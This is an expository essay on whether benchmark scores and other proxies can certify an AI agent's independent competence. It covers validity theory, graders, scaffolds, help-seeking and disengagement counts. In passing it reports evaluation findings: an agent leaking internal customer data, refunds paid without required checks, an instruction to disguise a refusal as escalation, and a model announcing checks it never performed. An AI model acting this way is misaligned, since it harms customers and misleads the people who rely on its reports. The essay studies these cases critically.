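# Whether proxy measures can certify the independent competence of AI agents

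## The question and its terms

A company that wants an AI agent to work without supervision has to decide whether the agent is good enough, mostly from test results. For example, an online shop has an agent that handles refund requests, and it passed 90 out of 100 invented requests in a test. The shop now wants to let the agent issue refunds without an employee checking them. The question is whether the 90 passes show that the agent is good enough to do this.

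Strictly, the test results show only that one piece of software passed one particular checker on 90 particular tasks, on one occasion. The shop infers that the agent would do about as well on other test tasks, with real customers, and without help, and that nine in ten is good enough when the agent is paying out money. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, make the same point about AI testing in general. People present accuracy figures as direct measurements of capability, but treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes some theory of what being capable means.

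### Agents, competence and proxies

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a summary of a Brookings Institution workshop, lists definitions based on the use of tools, others based on the capacity to perceive, plan and act, and some that require continual learning. For questions of testing, it is enough to define an agent as an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools or controlling a machine. The refund agent, which looks up orders and issues payments, fits this definition, and so does a self-driving car.

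The refund agent has two parts. One is a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. The other is the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions (some sources call it a harness). The scaffold can determine whether a model scores well or badly. In *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test with simulated customers, the software runs a tool only when the model writes a bracketed command on a line of its own. Muse Glimmer 30B often failed to do this, and 660 of its 1,452 customer-service conversations (45.5%) contained no tool call. No other model with comparable records had more than nine such conversations. In one conversation, Muse Glimmer announced a look-up or a check in seven consecutive replies but never carried one out, so the conversation didn't show whether it could apply the shop's returns policy.

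That conversation was a failed performance, but it doesn't settle whether the model is competent. Competence is a lasting ability, while performance is what happens on one occasion. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Firestone (2020) applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the gap with two students, one who passes by cheating without knowing the material, and one who knows it but fails from anxiety. It adds that language model researchers look almost only for undeserved passes, not undeserved failures.

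Harding and Sharadin define capability more exactly in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*. As *Just aware enough* (2026) summarises their definition, a model has a capability if, under appropriate conditions, it would reliably succeed when it "tries". One lucky success is therefore not enough, and neither is success through memorised answers. Independent competence is the narrower ability to do a stated kind of work to a stated standard without human help during the work, and what counts as help needs careful definition.

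Evaluators can't observe any of this directly. They see performance on specific tasks and have to infer the capability behind it, as *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out. So they use a proxy, something easily measured that stands in for what they want to know. A test's construct is the attribute it is meant to measure, which for the shop is competence at handling refunds. The criterion is the real-world outcome the shop could check the score against, such as the share of next year's refunds that an auditor finds correct. The target domain is the full range of situations the agent will have to handle, including dishonest customers. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether each attempt passes.

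There are three main kinds of proxy for independent competence. The first is distance, which developers of self-driving vehicles count along with events such as crashes and disengagements (when the system switches itself off or a human takes over). The second is human working time. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, then estimate the task length at which the agent's predicted success rate drops to a stated level, usually 50%. That length is the agent's time horizon. The third and simplest is the number of tasks completed, such as the shop's 90 out of 100.

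### From a score to a certificate

The shop wants to conclude that its agent may issue refunds without review. To get there from the score it needs five premises:

1. The grader recorded the score correctly.
2. The 100 tasks represent others of their kind.
3. The result carries over to the target domain.
4. The result was the agent's own.
5. The cut score, the score at or above which the test counts as passed, suits the decision.

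Laying out the reasoning behind a test in this way is an old idea in education. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, used the example of a college algebra test that sends students at or above a cutoff to calculus and the rest to a remedial course. That decision assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures that algebra, and that the cutoff is in the right place. For Kane, a test is valid for a particular use if such reasoning is sound, so the same test can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, a guide for medical educators, set out his scheme as four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. The list above adds a separate premise about whose result it was, and any of the five can fail while the other four hold.

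The first possible error is in the recording. Even if the tasks are a fair sample of what the shop will meet, nobody helped the agent, and the cut score is sensible, the 90 may be wrong, because a refund can look correct when it isn't. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated support desk with a written procedure that requires the agent to confirm eligibility before any money moves. The payment tool pays whether or not the agent has checked. Mohammadi planted a single fault in each copy of a correct run and had a mid-sized language model act as grader. Four of the six types of fault, including a refund without the eligibility check, left the wording of the agent's closing reply unchanged. When the grader saw only the customer's request and that reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the faultless originals just as often, so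 its flags didn't distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all the faults of those four types and raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs. It still caught only 18% of the replies that contained an invented promise.

Graders that inspect the shop's records miss other kinds of failure. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of agents that serve simulated customers, notes that a pass may be necessary but not sufficient for success, since the agent might issue a return that the customer never confirmed. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a refund case in which the agent wrote in its notes that internal flags should be kept from the customer, then disclosed details from the customer's internal profile in its reply. A grader that checked only whether money had moved would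 have missed the disclosure.

Suppose the shop has a perfect grader but took its 100 tasks from whatever cases were easiest to find, mostly simple returns at full price. Mohammadi's support desk also gets cases involving restocking fees, expired return windows, non-refundable items, orders that belong to somebody else and orders already refunded. An agent could pass 90 of the simple cases and fail most of the others. Poor sampling is common in AI testing. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks (sets of tasks with a scoring rule) for language models and found that only 17.1% had drawn any of their items at random. Memorisation causes a similar problem. If the 100 tasks were in the model's training data, as Tabassi and colleagues warn can happen, passing them may reveal little about how the agent would do on tasks that were not.

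If the shop drew its 100 tasks at random, it could at least say how uncertain its figure is. With 90 passes, the usual 95% interval for the long-run success rate would run from about 82% to 95%. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

Sampling well from a test's own tasks doesn't establish how the agent will handle requests the test's designers never thought of. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes some difficult requests. In one task, a customer demands a refund far above the agent's limit, and the Finance approval it would need does not exist. The agent answers wrongly if it promises the money or claims to have passed the request on. Another task has two customer accounts that look alike. In a third, the company's own instructions tell the agent to hide a refusal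 by saying that the request is with Finance. If the shop's 100 tasks included nothing like these, its score is weak evidence about such cases, even if it adds many more tasks of the kind it already has.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, connects this difficulty to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald seen so far fits the description "green", but also fits "green if first examined before a certain future date, and otherwise blue". These observations can't establish which description is right, although the two predict different colours for emeralds first examined from that date on. In the same way, 90 passes fit both "handles refunds" and "handles refunds when the records are complete and the customer is honest". Only tasks with incomplete records or a dishonest customer can decide between them. The boundary between "others of their kind"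 and the wider target domain is partly a matter of judgement, and Kane himself saw no sharp line between generalisation and extrapolation.

An agent may pass a test partly because someone helped it. Suppose that in 15 of the 90 passes the agent asked which of two orders the customer meant, and a member of the test staff told it. All 15 refunds were correct, and the grader rightly recorded them as correct. But the agent completed only 75 without help, and the staff won't be there to answer its questions after the test.

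Help from software is harder to classify. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a task in which a customer wants $989.70 for a tablet refunded to a Mastercard. She paid with a gift card, and the policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card already on her profile. A layer of software between the model and the shop's records intercepted a proposed action and returned the reason to the model, and the attempt passed. The pass is a result for the shop's own agent only if the shop installs the model with the same layer, because the model with a different scaffold is a different agent.

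The remaining question is where to set the cut score. Even if the shop's agent gets nine requests in ten right with real customers and no help, it will make about 200 mistakes a week at 2,000 requests. The shop may still benefit from using the agent if most of those mistakes are refusals that a customer can reverse with one email, but not if they are payments to people who have learned how to fool it. Whether the score is high enough also depends heavily on how many of the mistakes an employee's review would have caught, just as Kane's cutoff for calculus makes sense only if the remedial course helps the students sent to it.

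Medical educators face the same limit. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* finds the evidence for a checklist on setting up a surgical robot good enough for use in training but not yet for accreditation. Mohammadi reached a similar verdict on the grader that checked each step, judging 100 clean runs too few to certify it for live use. The grader raised no false alarms in those runs, but that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real cases were faulty, only 55% of the grader's alarms would be correct.

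The argument can also fail when the evidence at every step is good. The model's developer may publish a sound benchmark result, and the shop may run a sound pilot in which employees approve each refund before it goes out. But the benchmark tests the model with the developer's scaffold, and the pilot tests the agent together with its reviewers, so neither tests the agent working alone in the shop. Reynolds quotes Kane's later remark that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", and adds that the links must first form a chain. He also cites legal-research tools that vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (invented statements) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

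### Why use proxies at all?

A test of 100 invented requests costs the shop little, and nobody loses money when the agent gets one wrong. Because so much can go wrong with such a test, the shop might prefer to watch the agent at work instead. Tabassi and colleagues hold that benchmarks can't replace trials in realistic settings, but they also note that field testing is expensive.

A test can also include situations that an observer would miss. Cook and Hatala defend simulated patients in medical exams because examiners can hold conditions constant and stage rare or dangerous situations safely. The shop might see fraud through a stolen account twice a year, but a tester can stage it twenty times in a morning. Constant conditions also let the shop compare the scores of two agents given the same 100 tasks under the same rules, which it couldn't do if one had worked through the Christmas rush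 and the other through a quiet February.

Counts are also hard to dispute. Two managers may never agree on whether an agent has good judgement, but they can both read a log and see whether a payment went out. They may still disagree about what the count means, but they agree on more than they would if they had only their impressions.

Any judgement of an agent's competence requires observing it on enough requests. An agent that gets one refund request in five wrong has about an 11% chance of handling ten in a row without a mistake, so ten correct refunds are weak evidence of competence. Its chance of handling 100 in a row correctly is about two in ten billion. Both figures assume that mistakes are independent, which may not hold if the requests are near-copies of the same easy one.

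## What makes a test valid

Specialists in testing have argued since the 1950s about what must be true for a score to mean what people take it to mean. Kane's view is that validity depends on the reasoning from score to decision, and it has two main rivals. These three accounts can lead to different conclusions about the same test of the same agent, so it matters which one a certificate is based on.

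Suppose a software company wants an agent to maintain one of its products, which includes fixing bugs that users report, updating the outside code the product depends on, closing security holes, and leaving code that other people can still change. The company gives the agent 100 old bug reports, and automated checks accept 80 of its fixes. A manager concludes that the agent can maintain software alone.

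### Three accounts of validity

By the early 1950s psychologists had two established ways to defend a test. They could show that its scores correlated with an accepted criterion, or that its questions fairly sampled a defined body of content. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) dealt with attributes such as anxiety, for which nobody accepts any single criterion or body of content as adequate. A tester can keep checking each criterion against a better one without ever reaching a final one.

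They proposed instead to define a construct by the laws in which it occurs, which connect it to other constructs or to things people can observe. They called the whole system a nomological network. Temperature is one of their examples. People first judged heat by touch. They then found that a column of mercury rose when things felt hotter, that observers agreed on the reading, and that samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. The kinetic theory eventually explained why. People no longer check thermometers by touch, although touch was the original criterion.

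The company could build a small network around software maintenance. If the test measures maintenance ability, agents with higher scores should have fewer of their fixes reversed in the live product. Their scores should also hold up on private code and shouldn't depend much on how neatly the bug report is written. If these predictions hold, the company has some reason to read the 80 passes as evidence about maintenance. If one fails, Cronbach and Meehl allow three explanations: the test doesn't measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the study was flawed. A company that changes its theory to fit the result needs fresh data to test the new version.

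The people who use the test must also accept the same network. Suppose one engineer counts only closed bug reports as maintenance, while another also counts keeping the code readable. The first could conclude that the test measures maintenance, and the second could conclude from the same results that it doesn't.

Cronbach and Meehl had already written that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick made inferences and their effects central to validity. He called the old division into content, criterion and construct validity fragmented and incomplete, mainly because it left out the social consequences of using scores and the values implied by what scores are taken to mean when people act on them. At the software company, for example, engineers might stop learning their own code because the agent closes every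 report.

Kane's step-by-step argument provides a procedure for applying this view. For Kane, the manager's conclusion is too vague to judge until someone specifies how the company will use it. The same 80 passes might justify letting the agent draft fixes for engineers to review, but not letting it release fixes overnight.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much simpler definition, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this definition, validity is a fact about the test, whether or not anyone has gathered evidence for it. They argued that researchers who want that evidence should study how the attribute affects the scores, not how it relates to other attributes.

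A correlation can't establish validity in this sense. In Borsboom's example, the loudness of thunder may correlate almost perfectly with the intensity of lightning, yet a sound meter doesn't measure light. For the company's test to be valid, agents must differ in some real ability to maintain software, and those differences must cause the differences in their scores.

### Where the verdicts differ

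Suppose all 100 bug reports come from public projects, and agents' scores differ only because some have memorised more of the published fixes. The larger models have memorised more, and they also happen to be better at maintenance, so the scores still put the agents in the right order. For Borsboom, the test is invalid because differences in memorisation cause the differences in scores. Under Kane's account, the company could still use the test to choose between these agents, as long as it had evidence that the order held. But it couldn't infer that an agent would fix 80% of the faults in the company's private code. A company that followed Cronbach and Meehl would discover the problem only if its network included a prediction about private code and somebody tested that prediction.

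The verdicts reverse if the test does respond to a real ability but the product is a hospital's prescription system. Borsboom would call the test valid and treat whether to rely on the agent as a separate question. Kane and Messick treat that question as part of validity. If one fix in five is wrong and nobody reviews the fixes, the argument for letting the agent work alone fails, even if the test measures the ability well.

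There may also be no single ability to measure. Fixing bugs, updating libraries and judging which complaints to ignore could be separate skills that one job happens to combine. Borsboom treats income, education and neighbourhood as parts of a person's socioeconomic status, not effects of it. On this view, a score that combines them is a constructed index, and asking whether it validly measures status makes little sense. A combined maintenance score might be such an index. Kane's account still applies, because the company can ask whether a given value of the index supports a given decision. Cronbach and Meehl would expect the parts to correlate only if the theory of maintenance implied that they should.

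A certificate permits a use, so Kane's account fits it best. The company should still ask Borsboom's question about what produced the differences in scores, because scores can correlate well with a outcome even when something other than competence produced those differences. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, notes proposals to treat the three accounts as complementary, with networks supplying the theory, Kane's arguments addressing use, and causal explanations added where researchers can find them.

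### The evidence each step needs

Each of Kane's four inferences needs its own evidence. For scoring, the company needs to know that the automated checks accept good fixes and reject bad ones. Engineers could examine a random sample of both accepted and rejected fixes without knowing which were which. (Faulty checks are common enough in tests of agents to need separate treatment.)

Generalisation needs evidence that another 100 bug reports of the same kind, or another run on the same 100, would give about the same result. Testers can measure this as reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between agents rather than from chance. Suppose agents' long-run success rates on such bugs have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. For agents with success rates near 80%, the random selection of 100 bugs adds an error with a standard deviation of about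 4 points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 / 100). Reliability is then 10² / (10² + 4²), or about 0.86. With 25 bugs, the error doubles to 8 points and reliability falls to about 0.61.

A reliable test can still be invalid. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of a set of airline booking tasks. Such an agent would get the same score every time, but the score would not measure its ability to book flights. Agreement between graders does not make a test valid either. Caban describes an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Graders could agree perfectly about those conversations even if no real customer would have them.

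Cronbach and Meehl observed that stable scores can count against a test. If an agent is supposed to learn a company's code as it works, its score should rise between the first month and the sixth. An unchanged score would suggest that the test doesn't measure what the agent learned.

Extrapolation, the step from the test to the target domain, requires several kinds of evidence. One is content evidence, which concerns whether the tasks cover the work. A test made of one hundred bug reports may cover bug fixing well, but it covers maintenance as a whole poorly because it leaves out library updates and security holes. Tasks can also be narrow in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because students sit it without calculators. A language model's score on it therefore wouldn't predict how the model handles large numbers.

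Criterion evidence compares scores with an outcome outside the test. The company could give the test to ten agents, let each work on the live product under review, and see whether the higher scorers have fewer fixes reversed over six months. Testers call such evidence predictive when the outcome comes later, and concurrent when they collect the scores and the outcome at about the same time. Only a few studies have checked agents' scores against real work. A criterion can also be poor. In one of Cronbach and Meehl's examples, a psychiatrist rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. If a test result differs from that rating, the test may not be at fault. Reversed fixes are a similarly poor criterion if engineers reverse whatever they find unfamiliar.

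Convergent evidence is agreement between different measures of the same construct. If a second test, written by other people and based on other code, ranks the agents similarly, the ranking is less likely to be an accident of the first test. Discriminant evidence shows that scores don't track things the construct excludes. If the company's scores correlated more strongly with agents' skill at producing a required file format than with their results on the second maintenance test, they would largely measure formatting skill. Structured formats can be difficult for models in themselves, and Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed required them for at least some answers.

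To make the decision, the company needs evidence of how much harm a bad fix does before somebody notices it, how often its own engineers make similar mistakes, and what they would do with the time saved. The test results don't include this evidence, and more testing of the same kind wouldn't provide it.

### Can validity have a number?

Cronbach and Meehl thought the evidence on a test's validity could seldom be combined into one figure, but they showed how to set limits. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common. In their example, a supposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity. The test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for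 some creativity, so tentatively at least 36% does reflect it. The true share therefore seems to lie between 36% and 84%. The software company could make the same calculation, using memory for public code in place of arithmetic and fixes that survive in the live product in place of the laboratory problem, and would probably get a similarly wide range.

Caban's formula multiplies the validity of three stages of a test: writing the tasks, simulating the users and judging the results. If the stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, only 42% remains (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). He calls the formula a heuristic, not a theorem, and he could not quantify the judging stage for any of the five widely used agent test configurations he applied it to. The 42% is therefore an illustration of how errors can accumulate rather than a measurement.

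### What benchmark builders do

The review by Bean and colleagues is the broadest check so far on whether people who build tests for language models gather such evidence. They began with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a language model, screened out most of those, and 29 expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445. For each paper, they recorded what the benchmark was supposed to measure, where its tasks came from, how it scored answers, and what its authors concluded.

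Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. To choose at least some of their items, 55.2% of the papers mapped the range of possible tasks and picked deliberately from it, and 46.2% filtered a larger set by stated rules. These groups overlap with each other and with the minority that drew any items at random. Another 12.3% used only data that was easy to get. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence of validity, 35.2% compared the benchmark with similar ones, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

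These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it covered language models in general, not only agents. Still, nearly half the papers gave no argument that their test measured what it was supposed to measure, and moderate disagreement between reviewers wouldn't change that finding much.

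A benchmark that is weak evidence for one claim may be good evidence for a narrower one. Bean and colleagues consider the GSM8K problem set generally valid as a test of school arithmetic, but they are more doubtful about it as a test of logical reasoning. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) build a framework on this point in *Measurement to Meaning*. They start with the claim rather than the test, and ask whether it concerns something directly measurable or an abstract construct. They call anything directly measurable a criterion, which is broader than using the word only for outcomes in real work. They then ask whether the claim goes beyond the property the test measured, and whether the reasoning from one to the other relies on a construct.

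A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measured. In the paper's main example, an AI system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Inferring that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook takes relatively little extra evidence, because both draw on some of the same techniques. Inferring that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert takes far more, including evidence about kinds of reasoning that Olympiad problems never require.

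The manager's claim is of the second sort. "It would fix about 80% of similar bugs in similar code" goes slightly beyond the result. "Fewer than 5% of its fixes will be reversed next year" goes further, but the company can check it by waiting. "It can maintain software alone" covers work that the test left out and depends on a construct that nobody at the company has defined. Under the framework, the manager can avoid this problem by claiming less. If the company only needs the agent to fix small bugs in one product, it doesn't need a valid test of software maintenance.

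### The missing theory

Freiesleben thinks that claims about broad abilities are worth saving, and that Cronbach and Meehl's networks are the way to save them. He argues that Borsboom's account is currently too demanding. Researchers who study the internal workings of language models have found mechanisms for narrow things such as addition or the location of a landmark, but nothing comparable for reasoning. Kane's account avoids that problem, but Freiesleben thinks it does little to define reasoning. A network defines reasoning by specifying how it should relate to other abilities.

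He would therefore have researchers draw up the network before they write any tests. They would then build a test for each narrow task in it, combine the results into scores for broader abilities, and check whether those scores correlate as the network requires. For reasoning, he borrows the network from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human mental abilities that groups narrow tasks under broad abilities, with a general factor at the top. People who reason well also tend to have good working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it. A language model that scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest can happen, would conflict with the network. Language models are more practical to test this way than people, because researchers can give the same model hundreds of tests, more than a human volunteer would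 tolerate.

One objection is that this theory is about people, and there is no settled theory of machine abilities to replace it. Freiesleben concedes that applying the human theory to machines is a substantial assumption. He defends it as a starting point, partly because people who hear that a model can reason will understand "reason" as they would for a person. He expects the network for machines to diverge from the human one over time.

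This reply is only partly convincing. When a model's results on reasoning and working memory tests diverge, either the tests are bad or the human network doesn't fit machines. Freiesleben suggests suspecting the tests first, since benchmark design is still immature. That is sensible if the network is well supported, but its support is in doubt for machines. If researchers revise the network instead, they change what "reasoning" means and lose some of the match with ordinary usage that was the reason for borrowing the human network.

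Correlations across models are also hard to interpret. Newer and larger models tend to do better at most things, so tests of quite different abilities may correlate simply because the same models do well on all of them. A loose network would then fit almost any set of tests. Psychology has had the idea of these networks since 1955, but Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers there use them to quantify validity, as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

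The software company may not need a theory of machine abilities, though. Cronbach and Meehl allowed that a network built for a practical purpose can consist almost entirely of regularities among observable things. Predictions about reversed fixes, private code and badly written bug reports are of this kind. They come from what engineers know about maintenance and don't depend on any account of what goes on inside the agent. Such a network covers only the work it describes, so if the company later wanted the same agent to answer customers' complaints, it would need new predictions and new data to test them.

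## What counts as working independently

If few of the maintenance agent's fixes get reversed, the work was good, but that doesn't show who did it. An engineer may have rewritten half of the fixes before release, in which case the low number of reversals is partly due to her. Before the company lets an agent work on its software unsupervised, it has to know how much people contributed to the fixes as well as how good they were.

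Suppose the company tries four agents. The first fixes bugs to the required standard overnight, unsupervised. The second is just as able, but an engineer approves each of its changes, so nobody knows how it would do without that review. The third also runs overnight unsupervised, but half of its fixes are wrong. The fourth fixes most bugs by itself but asks an engineer when a bug report is ambiguous, and its fixes are good partly because it asks.

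*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. By that definition, a developer can give a weak agent a lot of autonomy or make a strong one consult its user before every action. An agent that fixes bugs overnight without its user and gets half of them wrong is working as independently as one that does the same job well. Running alone is therefore no evidence that an agent is competent.

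### Should asking for help count against an agent?

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents know when to ask questions. It uses 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five deliberate gaps where essential information was removed or made ambiguous or contradictory. In one task, the agent must count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races without being told how short a quick stop is. The agent can ask a simulated colleague, a language model that fills a gap only if the agent asks specifically about that gap.

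With all the information supplied in advance, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to ask for missing information, it solved 39.3%, the best result of the four models. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0% to 5.3%, and its questions resolved only 14.0% of the gaps. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask.

An agent that never asks does badly on these tasks because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved by guessing. Ordinary work probably has fewer gaps, some with obvious answers, so not asking should hurt performance less in practice. Still, the test shows that asking can be part of competence, since a human engineer would also have to ask what counts as a quick pit stop.

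Asking too many questions is also a fault. Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions by the harmonic mean of recall (the share of gaps the questions resolve) and precision (the share of questions that are relevant). This score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five has 80% recall and 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

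A question counts against an agent's competence if the answer was in the code, where the agent should have found it, but not if only the company knew the answer or could give permission. Both kinds of question count against a claim that the agent can work unattended, because an agent that asks at two in the morning and waits until nine hasn't done the job overnight. This is why the refund agent's 15 assisted passes didn't justify leaving it unattended.

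The company can't avoid the problem by telling the agent to ask all its questions at the start. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the text of the database tasks, without access to the databases, its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Most of the gaps became visible only once the work had begun.

### Where help enters

An answered question is easy to see in a log. People can help an agent at six points, and some of that help leaves no trace in the record of the run:

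1. Somebody selects the tasks, and may keep back the hard ones. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use coding agents, people still set the research priorities.
2. Somebody writes the instructions. The 90.7% that Claude Opus 4.6 scored with full information includes the work of whoever wrote that information down.
3. Developers build the scaffold, which can make the model try again after an error.
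4. A user steps in during the work to correct the agent or take over.
5. Somebody at a distance advises or steers a machine, such as a car with an empty driver's seat.
6. Somebody checks the result before anyone relies on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that an agent may look autonomous in the company's records although its customer reviews the output later.

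### How much the scaffold matters

The scaffold is the hardest of these to classify, because people build it beforehand and it then runs without them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that switching the scaffold alone changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The benchmark is a set of 500 real bug reports from public software projects.

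The gap was much larger on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

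The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but this explains almost none of the gap. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result with the Standard harness. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

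Other studies found much smaller effects. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5 (METR, 2026). Neither product did significantly better than METR's scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat METR's scaffold 50.7% of the time and Codex did so 14.5% of the time. One possible reason is that people mostly use these products interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas METR's tasks have no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted.

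The evidence also conflicts on whether the model or the scaffold matters more. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which pools results from many benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst models is 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues nearly the opposite for long tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, six leading models score within 4.9 points of each other with a common scaffold, but Claude Opus 4.5 gains 9.5 points when switched from that scaffold to Claude Code.

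These results are compatible. Zhang and colleagues restrict their claim to models of similar ability, which will perform similarly on a common scaffold. The pooled analysis estimates one average effect for each scaffold, so a scaffold that helps one model and hinders another may appear to have no effect. In METR's early measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in the simpler of its two scaffolds and GPT-5 did better in the more elaborate one, which suggests that this happens.

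How closely scaffolds agree on model rankings also depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures this agreement, with 1 being perfect, and reports 0.852 for one benchmark and 0.151 for another, though the lower figure is very uncertain. Comparisons based on few tasks are also noisy. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved a model's result by as much as four tasks out of 15, but repeating one test unchanged moved it by two.

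### Is the scaffold part of the agent?

Zhang and colleagues hold that a score is well defined only for a model and scaffold together. This suits a company buying an agent, since it will never run the model without a scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a similar case. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. The original scaffold had deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but its argument is reasonable, because a model that keeps its own reasoning from one action to the next isn't getting outside help.

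The case for treating the scaffold as separate is strongest when the aim is to compare models. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness to compare them on equal terms, and it expects a future system with human-like general ability to succeed without special support. Epoch AI warns that a scaffold tailored to each model may end up tuned to the test. A scaffold can also contain some of the answers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a report that one official scaffold for the customer-service test τ-bench gives the model worked examples that overlap with the test's own tasks.

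As with the refund agent, a company can rely on the test result when deciding whether to use the agent only if it installs the same scaffold used in the test. The scaffold's builders must also not have written it around the test's tasks. For judging the model by itself, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing it with several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.

### Counting interventions

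Developers of self-driving cars often test them with a safety driver, who disengages the automated mode and takes over when something seems to be going wrong. Miles per disengagement is the distance the car covers in automated mode divided by the number of disengagements. Suppose two equally able cars each drive 10,000 miles. One has a cautious safety driver, who takes over 10 times, and the other has a relaxed one, who takes over twice. The cars score 1,000 and 5,000 miles per disengagement, and the difference comes entirely from the drivers. If a driver never took over, the score would be infinite, whether the car made no mistakes or the driver failed to notice them.

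Small counts make the figure less certain still. Even if the relaxed driver's habits never change, two takeovers in 10,000 miles are compatible with a long-run average of anything from about 1,400 to 41,000 miles. (This is a 95% interval, and it assumes that takeovers occur independently and at a constant rate.)

The score also depends on where and when the car drives. In *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics*, Paz, Lai and colleagues (2020) ran a mail-delivery vehicle around a university campus, with the same safety driver making every intervention. The vehicle averaged 414 metres between interventions in the summer and 283 metres in the autumn. They attribute the drop to the students' return, which brought more traffic and pedestrians. They also criticise the disengagement reports that companies file in California because many omit the distance or time, and without the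 distance, readers can't tell whether five disengagements happened in 10 miles or 10,000.

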